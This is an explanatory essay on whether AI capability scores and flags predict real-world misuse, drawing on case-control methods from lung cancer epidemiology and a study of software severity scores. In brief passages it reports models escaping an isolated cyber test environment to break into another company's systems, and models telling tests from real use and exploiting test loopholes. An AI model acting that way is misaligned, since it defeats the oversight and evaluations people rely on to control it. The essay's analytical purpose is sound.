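# Testing whether AI capability scores predict real-world misuse with a case-control study

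## Capability scores, flags and the question of prediction

Before releasing an advanced AI model, the leading developers test how well it performs tasks that could help someone cause serious harm, mainly by making biological or chemical weapons or breaking into computer systems. Each test produces a capability score. Developers also set thresholds, and they flag a model if its score reaches one or if they cannot show that the model stays below it. They then protect the flagged model with refusals, classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), account checks, and limits on who may use it.

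This assumes that flagged models are more likely than others to attract misuse. Misuse here means that a person or group deliberately uses a model to cause or prepare harm, which excludes accidents and harm that a model does of its own accord. A case-control study, a method from epidemiology, could test the assumption. Epidemiologists collect documented cases of a disease, choose controls from the population that produced the cases, and look back to see whether a suspected risk factor was more common among the cases. In 2014, researchers used this design to test the severity scores that security teams use to rank software vulnerabilities. In a study of AI, the cases would be misused models and the risk factor would be a flag or a high capability score.

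### How developers test a model

In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) lists three main methods: automated assessments, expert red-teaming and human uplift trials.

In an automated assessment, the model answers questions or works through a task and software grades the result, so a developer can easily repeat the test on every new version. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, has 322 questions about laboratory practice, written by PhD-level virologists. Cyber tests are often exercises such as "capture the flag" (unrelated to the flags above), in which the model has to break into a deliberately weakened system. A cyber range extends this to a whole simulated network. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, describes known weaknesses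 of both. Solutions to public exercises may have been in the model's training data, and a cyber range may have no defenders.

In red-teaming, experts play the attacker. For its biological and chemical tests, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asks specialists to work through a harmful scenario with the model and then rate its help from 0 to 4. A 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, and a 4 means it offers insights that few people in the world could supply. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released with the models on 1 September, reports a median rating of 2 from the biologists. Two of the chemists found the model about as useful as a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it a 0, which suggests that such ratings depend heavily on who tests the model.

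An uplift trial compares people who have access to a model with people who do not. Zhang describes one from March 2026 in which novices with access to several leading models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices with only internet search. This is the most relevant of the three methods because it measures the difference a model makes to a person. It also takes the most effort, and Anthropic may skip it for models that do not advance the frontier of AI capability.

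Much of this testing uses a version of the model without safeguards, because refusals lower the scores. A capability score therefore describes the underlying model rather than the product most people use, which has safeguards.

### From a score to a flag

Most capability thresholds are written descriptions rather than numbers. OpenAI's "High" level for cyber, as the Frontier Model Forum recorded it in January 2026, covers a model that automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or that automates the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. Most frameworks use capability as a compromise between training compute, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, and risk, which is the real concern but very hard to estimate. No single test can settle whether a model fits a description like OpenAI's, so the Forum recommends weighing several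 kinds of evidence together. It acknowledges that nobody yet knows which combination is enough.

Anthropic's biology tests of Mythos 5.1 are an example. The company's CB-1 threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a known kind of weapon with catastrophic potential. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. On the Virology Capabilities Test it scored 0.58, against an expert average of 0.221. It did poorly on a third test, which involves getting past the checks that DNA suppliers run. It met all the criteria for only one of ten targets, and even "low concern" requires all ten. Anthropic has doubts about that test and plans to retire it.

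Anthropic states its conclusion from these results slightly differently in different parts of the card. In the summary, it judges that the model has CB-1 capabilities. Later, it writes that the results support the view that the model "may cross" the threshold, and it describes its earlier, weaker models as ones it "conservatively treated" as having crossed. Under either wording, the flag triggers real-time classifiers, controls on who can get an exemption from them, rewards for people who report weaknesses, a rapid response to jailbreaks (ways of getting a model past its safeguards), and protection of the model's weights against theft.

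A higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons and depends on whether the model could replace a scarce world-class specialist. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 does not reach it but restricted dual-use biology research anyway, so safeguards do not always match flags. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the models that followed in November, agreed with the company's decision not to declare CB-2 crossed but complained that nobody outside the company can tell what score would have counted as crossing it. In an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, MCNAIR urged Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties and to commission independent risk assessments.

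The link between capability scores and flags is looser for cyber. The summary of the same Anthropic card reports that Mythos 5.1 has the strongest cyber capabilities of any model the company has released, ahead of Claude Opus 5 on almost every cyber test in the card. The summary names no cyber threshold that the model has crossed, but Anthropic still restricts access to it. The general public gets Fable 5.1, which is the same model behind classifiers that Anthropic has set with "a wider safety margin" because of the increased capabilities. Only vetted people and organisations get direct access to Mythos 5.1. If a flag strictly means crossing a named threshold, Anthropic restricted this model for its cyber capabilities without flagging it. A study that sorts models into flagged and unflagged would need a rule for such cases.

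### "We cannot rule this out"

Many flags, then, reflect uncertainty about what a model can do. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons. The companies did not have to show that the models could actually provide such help.

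The lopsidedness arises because completing a task proves that a model can do it, while failing may only mean that the model had the wrong tools or instructions. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, exploited 5% of the software flaws of a certain type. Other researchers then put different supporting software around the same model, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Tests of this kind establish a lower limit on a model's abilities but no upper limit, so a careful developer will flag a model whose upper limit it cannot find.

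Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a low score is less reassuring than it used to be. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic also warned that clearly ruling this out might soon become impossible with the methods it had.

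### Three claims about a dangerous model

People who call a model dangerous may mean that it can do a certain task in a test, that it would help a real attacker, or that somebody will misuse it. The evidence for these claims varies greatly in quality.

Developers can state test performance as fact because they measured it, but they have less basis for claims about how much a model would help an attacker. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, compares two results. In one study, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, 153 participants did multistage work in a laboratory, and access to models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they completed it.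 Those models are now old, and a trial of that size could miss a modest effect, but the contrast is still a good reason not to treat a score on written work as a measure of what someone could do in a laboratory.

The gap looks narrower in cyber, because the whole operation takes place on computers. CSIS reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an internal cyber test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. This would not count as misuse, because the models misbehaved on their own, but it showed test skills working on a real target.

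Developers sometimes claim that a model would help real attackers. In June 2026, Anthropic stated that Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In the same passage, it judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models.

No test before release can settle whether anybody will misuse a model, because that depends on who wants to do harm, which model they pick, how many people use it and whether the safeguards hold. A flag doesn't measure any of these. But people treat it as a prediction of misuse when they use it to decide which models the public may use, and a case-control study can check that prediction against recorded cases of misuse.

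### The two-by-two table

To check it one has to sort models twice, by whether the developer flagged them and by whether anyone misused them. Suppose that there are 100 models and that the sorting comes out like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Misused | Not misused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 36 | 45 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 54 | 55 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Four quantities follow from the cells.

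- **Sensitivity** is the share of misused models that carried a flag: 9 of 10, or 90%.
- **Specificity** is the share of models not misused that carried no flag: 54 of 90, or 60%.
- The **base rate** is the share of all models that somebody misused: 10 of 100, or 10%.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of flagged models that somebody misused: 9 of 45, or 20%.

The flag looks impressive in the left-hand column, where it missed only one misused model, but less so in the top row, where four in five flagged models were never misused. The flag in this example does carry information, because a flagged model has a 20% chance of being among the misused, compared with 1 in 55, or a little under 2%, for an unflagged model. If the developers had assigned their 45 flags at random, we would expect about 10% of the models in each row to be misused.

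High sensitivity alone proves very little, because a developer could reach 100% by flagging every model, which would reduce specificity to zero. Flagging models in cases of doubt has a similar but smaller effect, since each extra flag raises sensitivity if the model was misused and lowers specificity if it was not.

Positive predictive value also depends on something that the test does not control. If *s* is the sensitivity, *p* the specificity and *r* the base rate, then

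positive predictive value = *s* × *r* / (*s* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*)).

With *s* at 0.9 and *p* at 0.6, as in the table, a base rate of 10% gives the 20% above. If only 1% of models ever met with misuse, the same flag would have a positive predictive value of about 2%. If half of them did, it would be 69%. The tests and thresholds are identical in all three situations. Anyone who wants to know what a flag means for one particular model therefore needs the base rate as well. (Case-control studies usually report a different figure, the odds ratio, which compares the odds of a flag among cases and among controls.)

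### What rests on a flag

A model's release can depend on its assessed capabilities. In the original version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework for catastrophic risks, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and clarified in April that it remains free to pause even where the policy does not require it.

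Access depends on it too. Zhang gives the example of Anthropic's first Mythos model, which the company withheld from the public because of its cyber capabilities. Anthropic has since routinely split its releases between Fable, which has safeguards, and Mythos, which has restricted access. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for November's models, with Mythos open to organisations that apply through verification programmes. The safeguards also affect legitimate users. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, because the classifiers were stopping too much harmless work, though virology and toxicology stayed off limits.

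Governments have begun to act on the same concerns. US export controls interrupted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in the summer of 2026. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the immediate cause was a jailbreak, and that the models returned with a classifier that blocks it in over 99% of cases. A jailbreak alarms a government only if the government believes the model is dangerous without its safeguards, and that belief comes largely from capability tests. Legislators have also built on the company frameworks, and GovAI names California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act as examples. A finding that flagged models attract no more misuse than others would weaken the case for much of this regulation, unless the safeguards had kept the misuse down.

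## How a case-control study works

In a case-control study, researchers compare people who have an outcome (the cases) with people who don't (the controls), and check whether each person was previously exposed to a suspected risk factor. Epidemiologists call this factor the exposure. If it is more common among the cases, it is associated with the outcome. In a cohort study, researchers start with exposed and unexposed people and wait to see who falls ill.

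In *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, Doll and Hill (1950) used the method to investigate why recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales had risen from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Better diagnosis probably explained some of the rise. The main suspected causes of the rest were air pollution and tobacco.

### From hospital wards to a comparison

Doll and Hill asked twenty London hospitals to notify them of patients with cancer of the lung, stomach, colon or rectum. The diagnosis on admission was sometimes wrong, so they later checked it against hospital records and reclassified patients where necessary. They left out anyone aged 75 or over because they doubted that very old patients could give reliable histories. Of the 2,140 patients who remained, 408 were not interviewed, mostly because they had gone home, were too ill or had died before the interviewer arrived, but none refused.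 The patients interviewed included 709 with lung cancer, 649 of them men.

For each of these patients, the interviewer looked for a control who had a disease other than cancer, was of the same sex and in the same five-year age group, and was in the same hospital at about the same time. If several patients qualified, the interviewer took the first on the ward list who was fit to talk.

Both groups answered the same questions about smoking. Almost everybody had tried a cigarette, so Doll and Hill defined a smoker as anyone who had smoked at least one a day for at least a year. They also interviewed 50 of the controls again after six months or more. The two sets of answers did not match exactly, but they were close enough for the interviews to show real differences between groups.

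The study's weak point was that the interviewers nearly always knew which patients had cancer, and where. They might have questioned the lung cancer patients harder, or rounded their answers up. Hospital mistakes made it possible to check for this, because 209 patients whom the interviewers believed to have lung cancer turned out not to have it. If the interviewers had been exaggerating, these patients would have been recorded as heavy smokers. Their recorded habits instead resembled those of the other patients without lung cancer, and differed sharply from those of the patients who had it.

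### The odds ratio

The results for men were as follows.

| | Smokers | Non-smokers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 647 | 2 | 649 |
| Other diseases | 622 | 27 | 649 |

Nearly all the men smoked, so the two groups look similar at first: 99.7% of the cases were smokers and 95.8% of the controls. The odds show the difference better. Among the cases, the odds of being a smoker were 647 to 2, or about 324. Among the controls, they were 622 to 27, or about 23. The odds ratio is the first figure divided by the second:

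(647 / 2) / (622 / 27) = (647 × 27) / (2 × 622) ≈ 14.0.

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no association. An odds ratio of 14 is a very strong association, but the estimate is imprecise because only two of the male cases were non-smokers. The usual approximate formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 59, and if four of the cases had been non-smokers, the odds ratio would have been 7.0. Among women the odds ratio was only about 2.5. Most women old enough to get lung cancer had never smoked or had started recently.

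The amount people smoked is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on a few non-smokers. Among male smokers, 26.0% of the cases smoked the equivalent of 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of the controls.

An association would also appear if lung cancer made people smoke, or if something else caused both. Doll and Hill rejected the first explanation because the patients had started smoking before they fell ill. They could not think of a common cause that would lead people to smoke and then, 20 to 50 years later, give them lung cancer. *When truth is unwelcome* (Thun, 2005) quotes Doll as being surprised by the "great reluctance" of most cancer researchers and physicians to accept the conclusion.

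### Why the odds ratio survives the sampling

About 51% of the male smokers in the table had lung cancer. That figure does not measure the danger of smoking, because Doll and Hill chose one control for every case, which fixed the share of cancer patients in the study at half. With four controls per case, the figure would have been about 21%, but the odds ratio would have been about the same.

The invented table of 100 AI models from the previous section shows why. Nine of the ten misused models carried a flag, as did 36 of the 90 models that nobody misused. The odds ratio for all 100 is (9 × 54) / (1 × 36), or 13.5. Now suppose a researcher keeps all ten misused models but samples only a third of the others, and this sample is perfectly representative, with 12 flagged models and 18 unflagged ones. The odds ratio is (9 × 18) / (1 × 12), which is still 13.5. But 9 of the 21 flagged models in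 the study were misused, or 43%, compared with 9 of 45, or 20%, in the full table.

*Understanding and reporting odds ratios as rate-ratio estimates in case-control studies* (Kerr, Greenland and colleagues, 2023) gives the general algebra. Let *a* and *b* be the numbers of exposed and unexposed people with the outcome, and *c* and *d* the numbers without it. The odds ratio in the population is *ad*/*bc*. A researcher who samples a fraction *k* of the people without the outcome will find about *kc* exposed and *kd* unexposed, and *k* cancels from the ratio. The risk among the exposed, however, changes from *a*/(*a* + *c*) in the population to *a*/(*a* + *kc*) in the sample. This assumes that exposed and unexposed people have the same chance of selection, so if exposed controls are easier to find, the odds ratio is wrong too.

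Researchers can undo the distortion if they know *k*. In the example, multiplying the sampled controls by three restores the original table and the true risk of 20%. *Excess Relative Risk as an Effect Measure in Case-Control Studies* points out that researchers usually don't know *k*. Doll and Hill tried a version of this correction by using their controls to estimate how many Londoners smoked each amount, then comparing those estimates with the number of cancer patients in each group. They estimated that the risk was 19 times as high for people who smoked about ten cigarettes a day as for non-smokers, and 49 times as high for those who smoked about 35. They called the assumptions speculative and stressed that the underlying figures were not actual risks, only roughly proportional to them.

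Most readers want to know how much more likely the outcome is for exposed people, which is a ratio of risks rather than of odds. Jerome Cornfield, a statistician at the US National Institutes of Health, worked out in 1951 when the two agree. Cornfield, in *A Statistical Problem Arising from Retrospective Studies*, later restated the argument. Let *P* be the share of the population with the disease, *p*₁ the share of diseased people who are exposed, and *p*₂ the share of healthy people who are exposed. The risk among the exposed is then

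*p*₁*P* / (*p*₁*P* + *p*₂(1 − *P*)),

and the risk among the unexposed has the same form with 1 − *p*₁ and 1 − *p*₂ in place of *p*₁ and *p*₂. When *P* is small, the first term in each denominator hardly matters, and the ratio of the two risks reduces to *p*₁(1 − *p*₂) / ((1 − *p*₁)*p*₂), which is the odds ratio. For the 100 models, where the outcome is fairly common at 10%, the odds ratio of 13.5 overstates the true risk ratio of 11. If there were a hundred times as many models that nobody misused, with the same share of flags, the two would be almost identical.

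Real studies usually have to account for several factors at once, so epidemiologists use logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds of disease as a constant plus a term for each factor. Prentice and Pyke (1979), in *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies*, showed that researchers can fit this model to case-control data as if they had followed people forward in time, and still get the right odds ratios and margins of error. The sampling affects only the constant, but researchers need the constant to calculate absolute risk. As with the simple table, they therefore can't get absolute risk from the case-control data alone.

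### Choosing the controls

Researchers use controls to estimate how common the exposure was in the population that produced the cases. The first part of *Selection of Controls in Case-Control Studies* (Wacholder, McLaughlin and colleagues, 1992) calls this population the study base. It consists of the people who would have counted as cases if they had developed the disease during the study. The controls need to represent this group, even if it is very different from the general public.

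Researchers can define a study base in advance, for example as everyone living in a certain city over five years, and then try to find every case. Or they can start with the cases, such as the patients of one hospital, and work out who else would have gone there if they had developed the same disease. The first approach makes it easy to sample controls but hard to be sure of finding every case. With the second, the cases are already known, but it is hard to tell who could serve as a control.

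In a study of male infertility, for example, an infertile man becomes a case only if he is trying to have children and sees a doctor about it. If the controls include men who would never have gone to a doctor, the study may find that infertility is associated with whatever distinguishes people who seek medical help. Wacholder and colleagues would therefore restrict the controls to men who would have sought help if they had needed it.

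Hospital controls like Doll and Hill's are a convenient substitute for a random sample of the study base. They work if the control patients would have gone to the same hospital had they developed the disease under study, and if the exposure is unrelated to why they were admitted. Doll and Hill examined both conditions. More of their lung cancer patients than controls came from outside London, because some of the hospitals were specialist centres. But the association with smoking was still present among 98 cases and 98 controls from district hospitals, all of whom lived in London. They also found no significant difference in smoking between patients with different types of disease other than lung cancer.

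With hindsight, they were too optimistic about the second point. Smoking also causes heart disease and other lung diseases, so some of the controls were probably in hospital because they smoked, which would have made the odds ratio too low. The evidence the US Surgeon General reviewed in 1964 fits this. According to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, 25 case-control studies gave a combined odds ratio of 5.43 for lung cancer, while seven cohort studies gave a mortality ratio of 10.8. Hospital controls are only one possible reason for the gap. The odds ratios in the individual case-control studies ranged from 0.8 to 35.4, so these studies were much better at establishing that there was an association than at measuring its strength.

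Researchers also have to measure exposure with equal accuracy in both groups. Wacholder and colleagues give an example in which the true odds ratio is 6. If the measurement has a sensitivity and specificity of 80% for the cases but is perfect for the controls, the observed odds ratio falls to 3.2. If it is equally poor for both groups, the ratio falls further, to 2.7. They still recommend equal accuracy, even though it made the estimate worse here, because equal errors usually pull the result towards no association, whereas unequal errors can push it in either direction and may create an association where none exists.

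### Sampling in proportion to time at risk

People join and leave a study base as they move house, die or develop the disease. Someone who spent ten years in it had ten times as long to become a case as someone who spent one year, and should have about ten times the chance of becoming a control. Researchers can achieve this by drawing controls each time a case occurs, from everyone at risk at that moment.

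Wacholder, Silverman and colleagues (1992), in the third part of *Selection of Controls in Case-Control Studies*, explain that the same person may serve as a control for several cases, and that a control who later develops the disease also becomes a case. Excluding people because of what happened to them later would be a mistake, since they were at risk when the earlier case occurred.

The sampling method determines what the odds ratio means. Pearce (2026), in *Collapsibility in case-control studies*, imagines 20,000 exposed and 20,000 unexposed people followed for ten years. Of these, 6,000 of the exposed and 3,000 of the unexposed develop a disease, on average halfway through the ten years. Three case-control studies of these people, each using a different sampling method, would give three different odds ratios.

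| Source of the controls | What the odds ratio estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People still healthy after ten years | Odds ratio | 2.43 |
| Everyone present at the start | Risk ratio | 2.00 |
| Time that people spent at risk | Rate ratio | 2.18 |

A rate ratio compares the number of cases per year at risk. Pearce writes that sampling by time at risk is now the norm and that epidemiologists rarely restrict controls to people still healthy at the end of the study. For a rare disease, all three methods give nearly the same result.

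Kerr and colleagues show that even with sampling by time, the analysis must compare cases with controls from the same moment if the exposure spreads during the study, as vaccination did during the Covid-19 pandemic. In one of their examples, exposure multiplies the rate of disease by 2.5 throughout, but the share of people exposed rises quickly. An analysis that matches on time gives 2.50, and one that ignores time gives 2.31. If the exposure's effect changes over time, even the matched odds ratio becomes an average that may be hard to interpret.

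### Matching and overmatching

Matching means choosing controls who resemble each case on some other factor. Doll and Hill matched on age and sex because both are related to smoking and to lung cancer, and a difference in either could have distorted the comparison. Researchers can often adjust for such differences afterwards, but that works badly if most of the cases are old and most of the controls are young. Matching ensures enough comparable people. It can also help with influences that are hard to measure. Controls from the same neighbourhood as a case, for instance, will tend to have a similar income and similar access to doctors.

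The analysis has to account for the matching. When controls are matched to cases on a factor related to the exposure, the two groups will also tend to have similar exposure, so a simple comparison between them will understate the exposure's effect. *The curse of dimensionality*, a study of childhood diarrhoea in Kenya, explains that comparing cases and controls within their matched sets removes this bias.

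With one control per case, a matched analysis uses only the pairs in which one person was exposed and the other wasn't. The odds ratio is the number of pairs in which only the case was exposed, divided by the number in which only the control was. Matching on something closely tied to the exposure wastes data, because it produces many pairs in which both people were exposed or neither was. Wacholder and colleagues give the example of yellow fingers, which are a sign of smoking but don't cause lung cancer. A study of smoking and lung cancer that matched on them would still get the right odds ratio on average, but with a much wider margin of error.

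Matching can also give the wrong answer. Oestrogen treatment can make the lining of the womb overgrow, which can lead to cancer. If researchers studying oestrogen and womb cancer match women on whether they have this overgrowth, they exclude the main route by which oestrogen causes the cancer, and the odds ratio will be too low. Epidemiologists call both kinds of mistake overmatching. A study of AI flags could make the second kind by matching models on general ability, because general ability is a large part of why developers flag a model.

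Researchers can't repair overmatching in the analysis, because they never collected the controls they would need. Matching also slows recruitment, researchers may have to drop cases for which they find no match, and they usually can't estimate the effect of the matching factor itself. Wacholder and colleagues recommend matching only on factors that affect the risk of disease and are of no interest in their own right.

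Once a study has about four controls per case, adding more usually improves precision only a little, although it can still help when the exposure has a large effect. A small study generally gains more from finding more cases, by covering a larger area or a longer period.

### When the exposure is a test result

The same design can be used to evaluate a test. The exposure is then a positive result, and the study measures how well the test separates people who have the outcome from people who don't. The 2014 study of software severity scores used the design this way. The cases provide an estimate of sensitivity and the controls an estimate of specificity. Positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct, is an absolute risk, so the problem described above applies to it. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues note in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, a collection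 of abstracts from a 2016 conference, that case-control studies cannot estimate it directly.

Researchers evaluating a test, unlike those studying a cause, don't have to rule out everything that might cause both the test result and the outcome, because a test can predict an outcome without causing it. But they have to be more careful about whom they include. For example, matching makes the controls less representative of people without the outcome, which distorts the estimate of specificity.

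A more common problem is that researchers compare people who are obviously ill with people who are obviously well. In 1978 Ransohoff and Feinstein warned in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that too narrow a range of patients can make a test look better than it is, a problem now known as spectrum bias. Suppose a blood test detects 95% of advanced cancers but only 60% of early ones. Researchers who recruit their cases from a ward for advanced cancer will measure a sensitivity of 95%. If half the cancer patients in ordinary practice have early cancer, the sensitivity there is 77.5%. Using healthy volunteers as controls similarly inflates specificity, because they rarely have the other illnesses that trigger false alarms.

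Ransohoff and Feinstein gave two examples of tests that had raised high hopes and then disappointed doctors, the carcinoembryonic antigen test for cancer and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test for bacterial infection. They also warned against letting the test result influence the diagnosis, because the test is then partly checked against its own result.

In 1999, Lijmer and colleagues reviewed 184 studies of diagnostic tests to estimate the size of the problem. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* reports that they found case-control designs overestimated performance about threefold compared with designs that recruited patients as they came. The threefold figure refers to the odds ratio between test result and disease, so the effect on sensitivity and specificity is smaller. For example, a test with a sensitivity and specificity of 80% has an odds ratio of 16, and tripling that to 48 is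 equivalent to raising both figures to about 87%. The share of healthy people who get a false alarm would then appear to be 13% instead of 20%, which could easily change a decision about whether to use the test.

These problems have persisted. *The diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for Lyme borreliosis in Europe* examined 57 case-control studies of blood tests for Lyme disease and judged all of them to have a high risk of bias in how they selected patients, because they left out people who were hard to diagnose. Many of the studies it reviewed had also chosen the cut-off for a positive result after seeing the data.

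The best protection is to sample cases and controls from one list of people who were all candidates for the test. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* tested this on patients with a suspected blood clot in a deep vein. It drew repeated case-control samples from the full list, and on average these gave much the same estimates of the test's accuracy as the full list did. Because the researchers knew the size of the list, they knew what fraction they had sampled and could also calculate absolute probabilities.

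### When the design is the right choice

The case-control design is most useful when the outcome is rare. Doll and Hill cite a lung cancer death rate of 10.6 a year per 100,000 men in the late 1930s, so researchers who followed 100,000 men for a year would have seen about eleven deaths. Doll and Hill instead interviewed 649 men who already had the disease, in about a year and a half. Hyde and colleagues regard the design as a poor way to evaluate most tests, but they used it to study hearing tests for children starting school because so few of the children had a hearing problem.

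A case-control study also saves time when the outcome takes long to appear. A cohort study of new smokers started in 1948 might have needed decades to produce an answer, but Doll and Hill could ask people about habits they had formed decades earlier. However, researchers have to rely on memories or on records made for another purpose.

A case-control study can also be used when an experiment would be impossible or unethical. Researchers could not ask half of a group of volunteers to smoke for thirty years, and no responsible developer would release dangerous models without safeguards to find out which ones criminals would use.

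## The study that tested software severity scores against real attacks

Security teams hear about far more software flaws, or vulnerabilities, than they can fix. Many decide which to fix first using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of each vulnerability from 0 to 10. In *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies*, Allodi and Massacci (2014) asked whether attackers actually use the vulnerabilities with high scores. They took their method from early research on smoking and lung cancer. The cases were vulnerabilities that attackers had used, and the exposure was a high CVSS score.

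They concluded that a team that fixes vulnerabilities because of their high scores does about as well as one that picks at random. This conclusion is harsher than their data justify, partly because they matched their samples on something that goes into the score. But later studies with much more data also found that CVSS is a poor predictor of which vulnerabilities attackers will use, and some found better predictors.

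### How CVSS produces a score

The study used version 2 of CVSS, which dates from 2007. *A Complete Guide to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 2.0*, by Mell, Scarfone and Romanosky, divides the metrics into three groups. The base group covers the fixed characteristics of a vulnerability. The temporal group covers characteristics that change over time, such as whether a patch exists, and the environmental group covers how much the affected systems matter to a particular organisation. "The CVSS score" nearly always means the base score, because that is the only one the US government's National Vulnerability Database supplies on a large scale.

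An analyst works out the base score from six ratings. Three concern exploitability: whether the attacker can strike from across the internet or needs to be closer (AV), how complex the attack is (AC), and how many times the attacker has to log in (Au). The other three concern impact, and record whether the loss of confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A) would be complete, partial or nil. Each rating stands for a fixed number. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, set out the formulas:

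exploitability = 20 × AV × AC × Au

impact = 10.41 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A))

base score = (0.6 × impact + 0.4 × exploitability − 1.5) × 1.176

The result is rounded to one decimal place, and a vulnerability with no impact scores 0. If an attacker can easily exploit a vulnerability over the internet without logging in, it scores 10.0 when all three losses are complete and 7.5 when all three are partial.

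These formulas don't account for how many people use the software, whether working attack code exists, or what an attacker would gain. CVSS was not designed to measure the risk of attack, but US federal guidance told organisations to use base scores to help decide what to fix first. Allodi and Massacci wanted to test this policy.

### Four datasets

| Dataset | Contents | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
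| National Vulnerability Database | Almost all publicly disclosed vulnerabilities | 49,599 |
| Exploit-DB | Vulnerabilities with public exploit code | 8,122 |
| Exploit kits | Vulnerabilities used by attack software on the black market | 103 |
| Symantec | Vulnerabilities used in real attacks | 1,277 |

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Security researchers often publish one to prove that a vulnerability is real, and it may do no more than crash the program, so an entry in Exploit-DB is not evidence of an attack. An exploit kit is a package that criminals install on a website to attack visitors' computers. Allodi and Massacci compiled the list of kits partly by exploring the black markets.

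The cases came from the fourth dataset, which was drawn from the public threat lists of Symantec, a large antivirus company. It recorded whether Symantec had seen attackers use a vulnerability, but not how often.

Symantec listed 2.6% of all the vulnerabilities in the National Vulnerability Database. In *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?*, a preprint of the study, Allodi and Massacci (2013) found that Symantec's list included 393 of the vulnerabilities in Exploit-DB, or 4.8%. It included 76% of the vulnerabilities in exploit kits.

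### Matching, and three measures

Comparing these lists directly could mislead, because many entries in the National Vulnerability Database concern obscure software that Symantec may never have monitored, and Symantec may have detected attacks better in some years than in others. For each vulnerability on Symantec's list, Allodi and Massacci therefore drew a random one from the dataset under study with the same disclosure year and impact type (the ratings for the three kinds of loss). They also excluded software that did not appear in Symantec's data. They repeated the sampling 400 times, which shows how much the results depend on which vulnerabilities are drawn, and reported the medians.

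They then sorted each sample by score and by whether Symantec had listed the vulnerability as attacked. For a threshold *t*, they calculated:

sensitivity = P(score ≥ *t* | attacked)

specificity = P(score < *t* | not attacked)

risk reduction = P(attacked | score ≥ *t*) − P(attacked | score < *t*)

One of the simpler versions in the preprint matched only on impact type. In a typical sample from the National Vulnerability Database, attackers had used 48 of the 960 vulnerabilities that scored 6 or more (5.0%) and 4 of the 289 that scored less (1.4%), so the risk reduction was about 3.6 percentage points.

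The idea came from research on seat belts, and the preprint compares its results with an estimate that belts prevent 43% of deaths. The comparison is loose because the seat belt figure is a proportion of the deaths that would otherwise occur, while the figure for vulnerabilities is a difference between two probabilities. In the example above, the risk falls from 5.0% to 1.4%, which would be a 72% reduction by the seat belt method.

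### What the score caught

In the 2014 study, a severity score threshold of 8 flagged nearly 80% of the attacked vulnerabilities (its sensitivity). It also flagged almost 70% of those that nobody had attacked, so its specificity was just over 30%.

The positive likelihood ratio combines the two figures. It compares how often the alarm sounds for attacked vulnerabilities with how often it sounds for the rest:

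positive likelihood ratio = sensitivity / (1 − specificity) ≈ 0.80 / 0.70 ≈ 1.1

The odds that a vulnerability with a high score is attacked are the odds before seeing the score multiplied by this ratio. If 2.6% of vulnerabilities are attacked, a score of 8 or more raises the probability to about 2.9% and a lower score reduces it to about 1.7%, which wouldn't change many people's decisions about whether to install a patch.

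The risk reductions for a score of 6 or more were as follows.

| Rule | Risk reduction |
|---|---|
| CVSS of 6 or more | 4% |
| CVSS of 6 or more, among vulnerabilities with public exploit code | 42% |
| CVSS of 6 or more, among vulnerabilities in exploit kits | 80% |

The last row does not show that CVSS works very well for exploit kits. In the preprint, the runs that produced a figure of 80% used only 53 vulnerabilities from the kits. Fifty of them scored 6 or more, and attackers had used 40 of those. The other three had low scores and no recorded attacks. The 80% therefore depends on those three, and nearly all the useful information comes from a vulnerability being in a kit at all.

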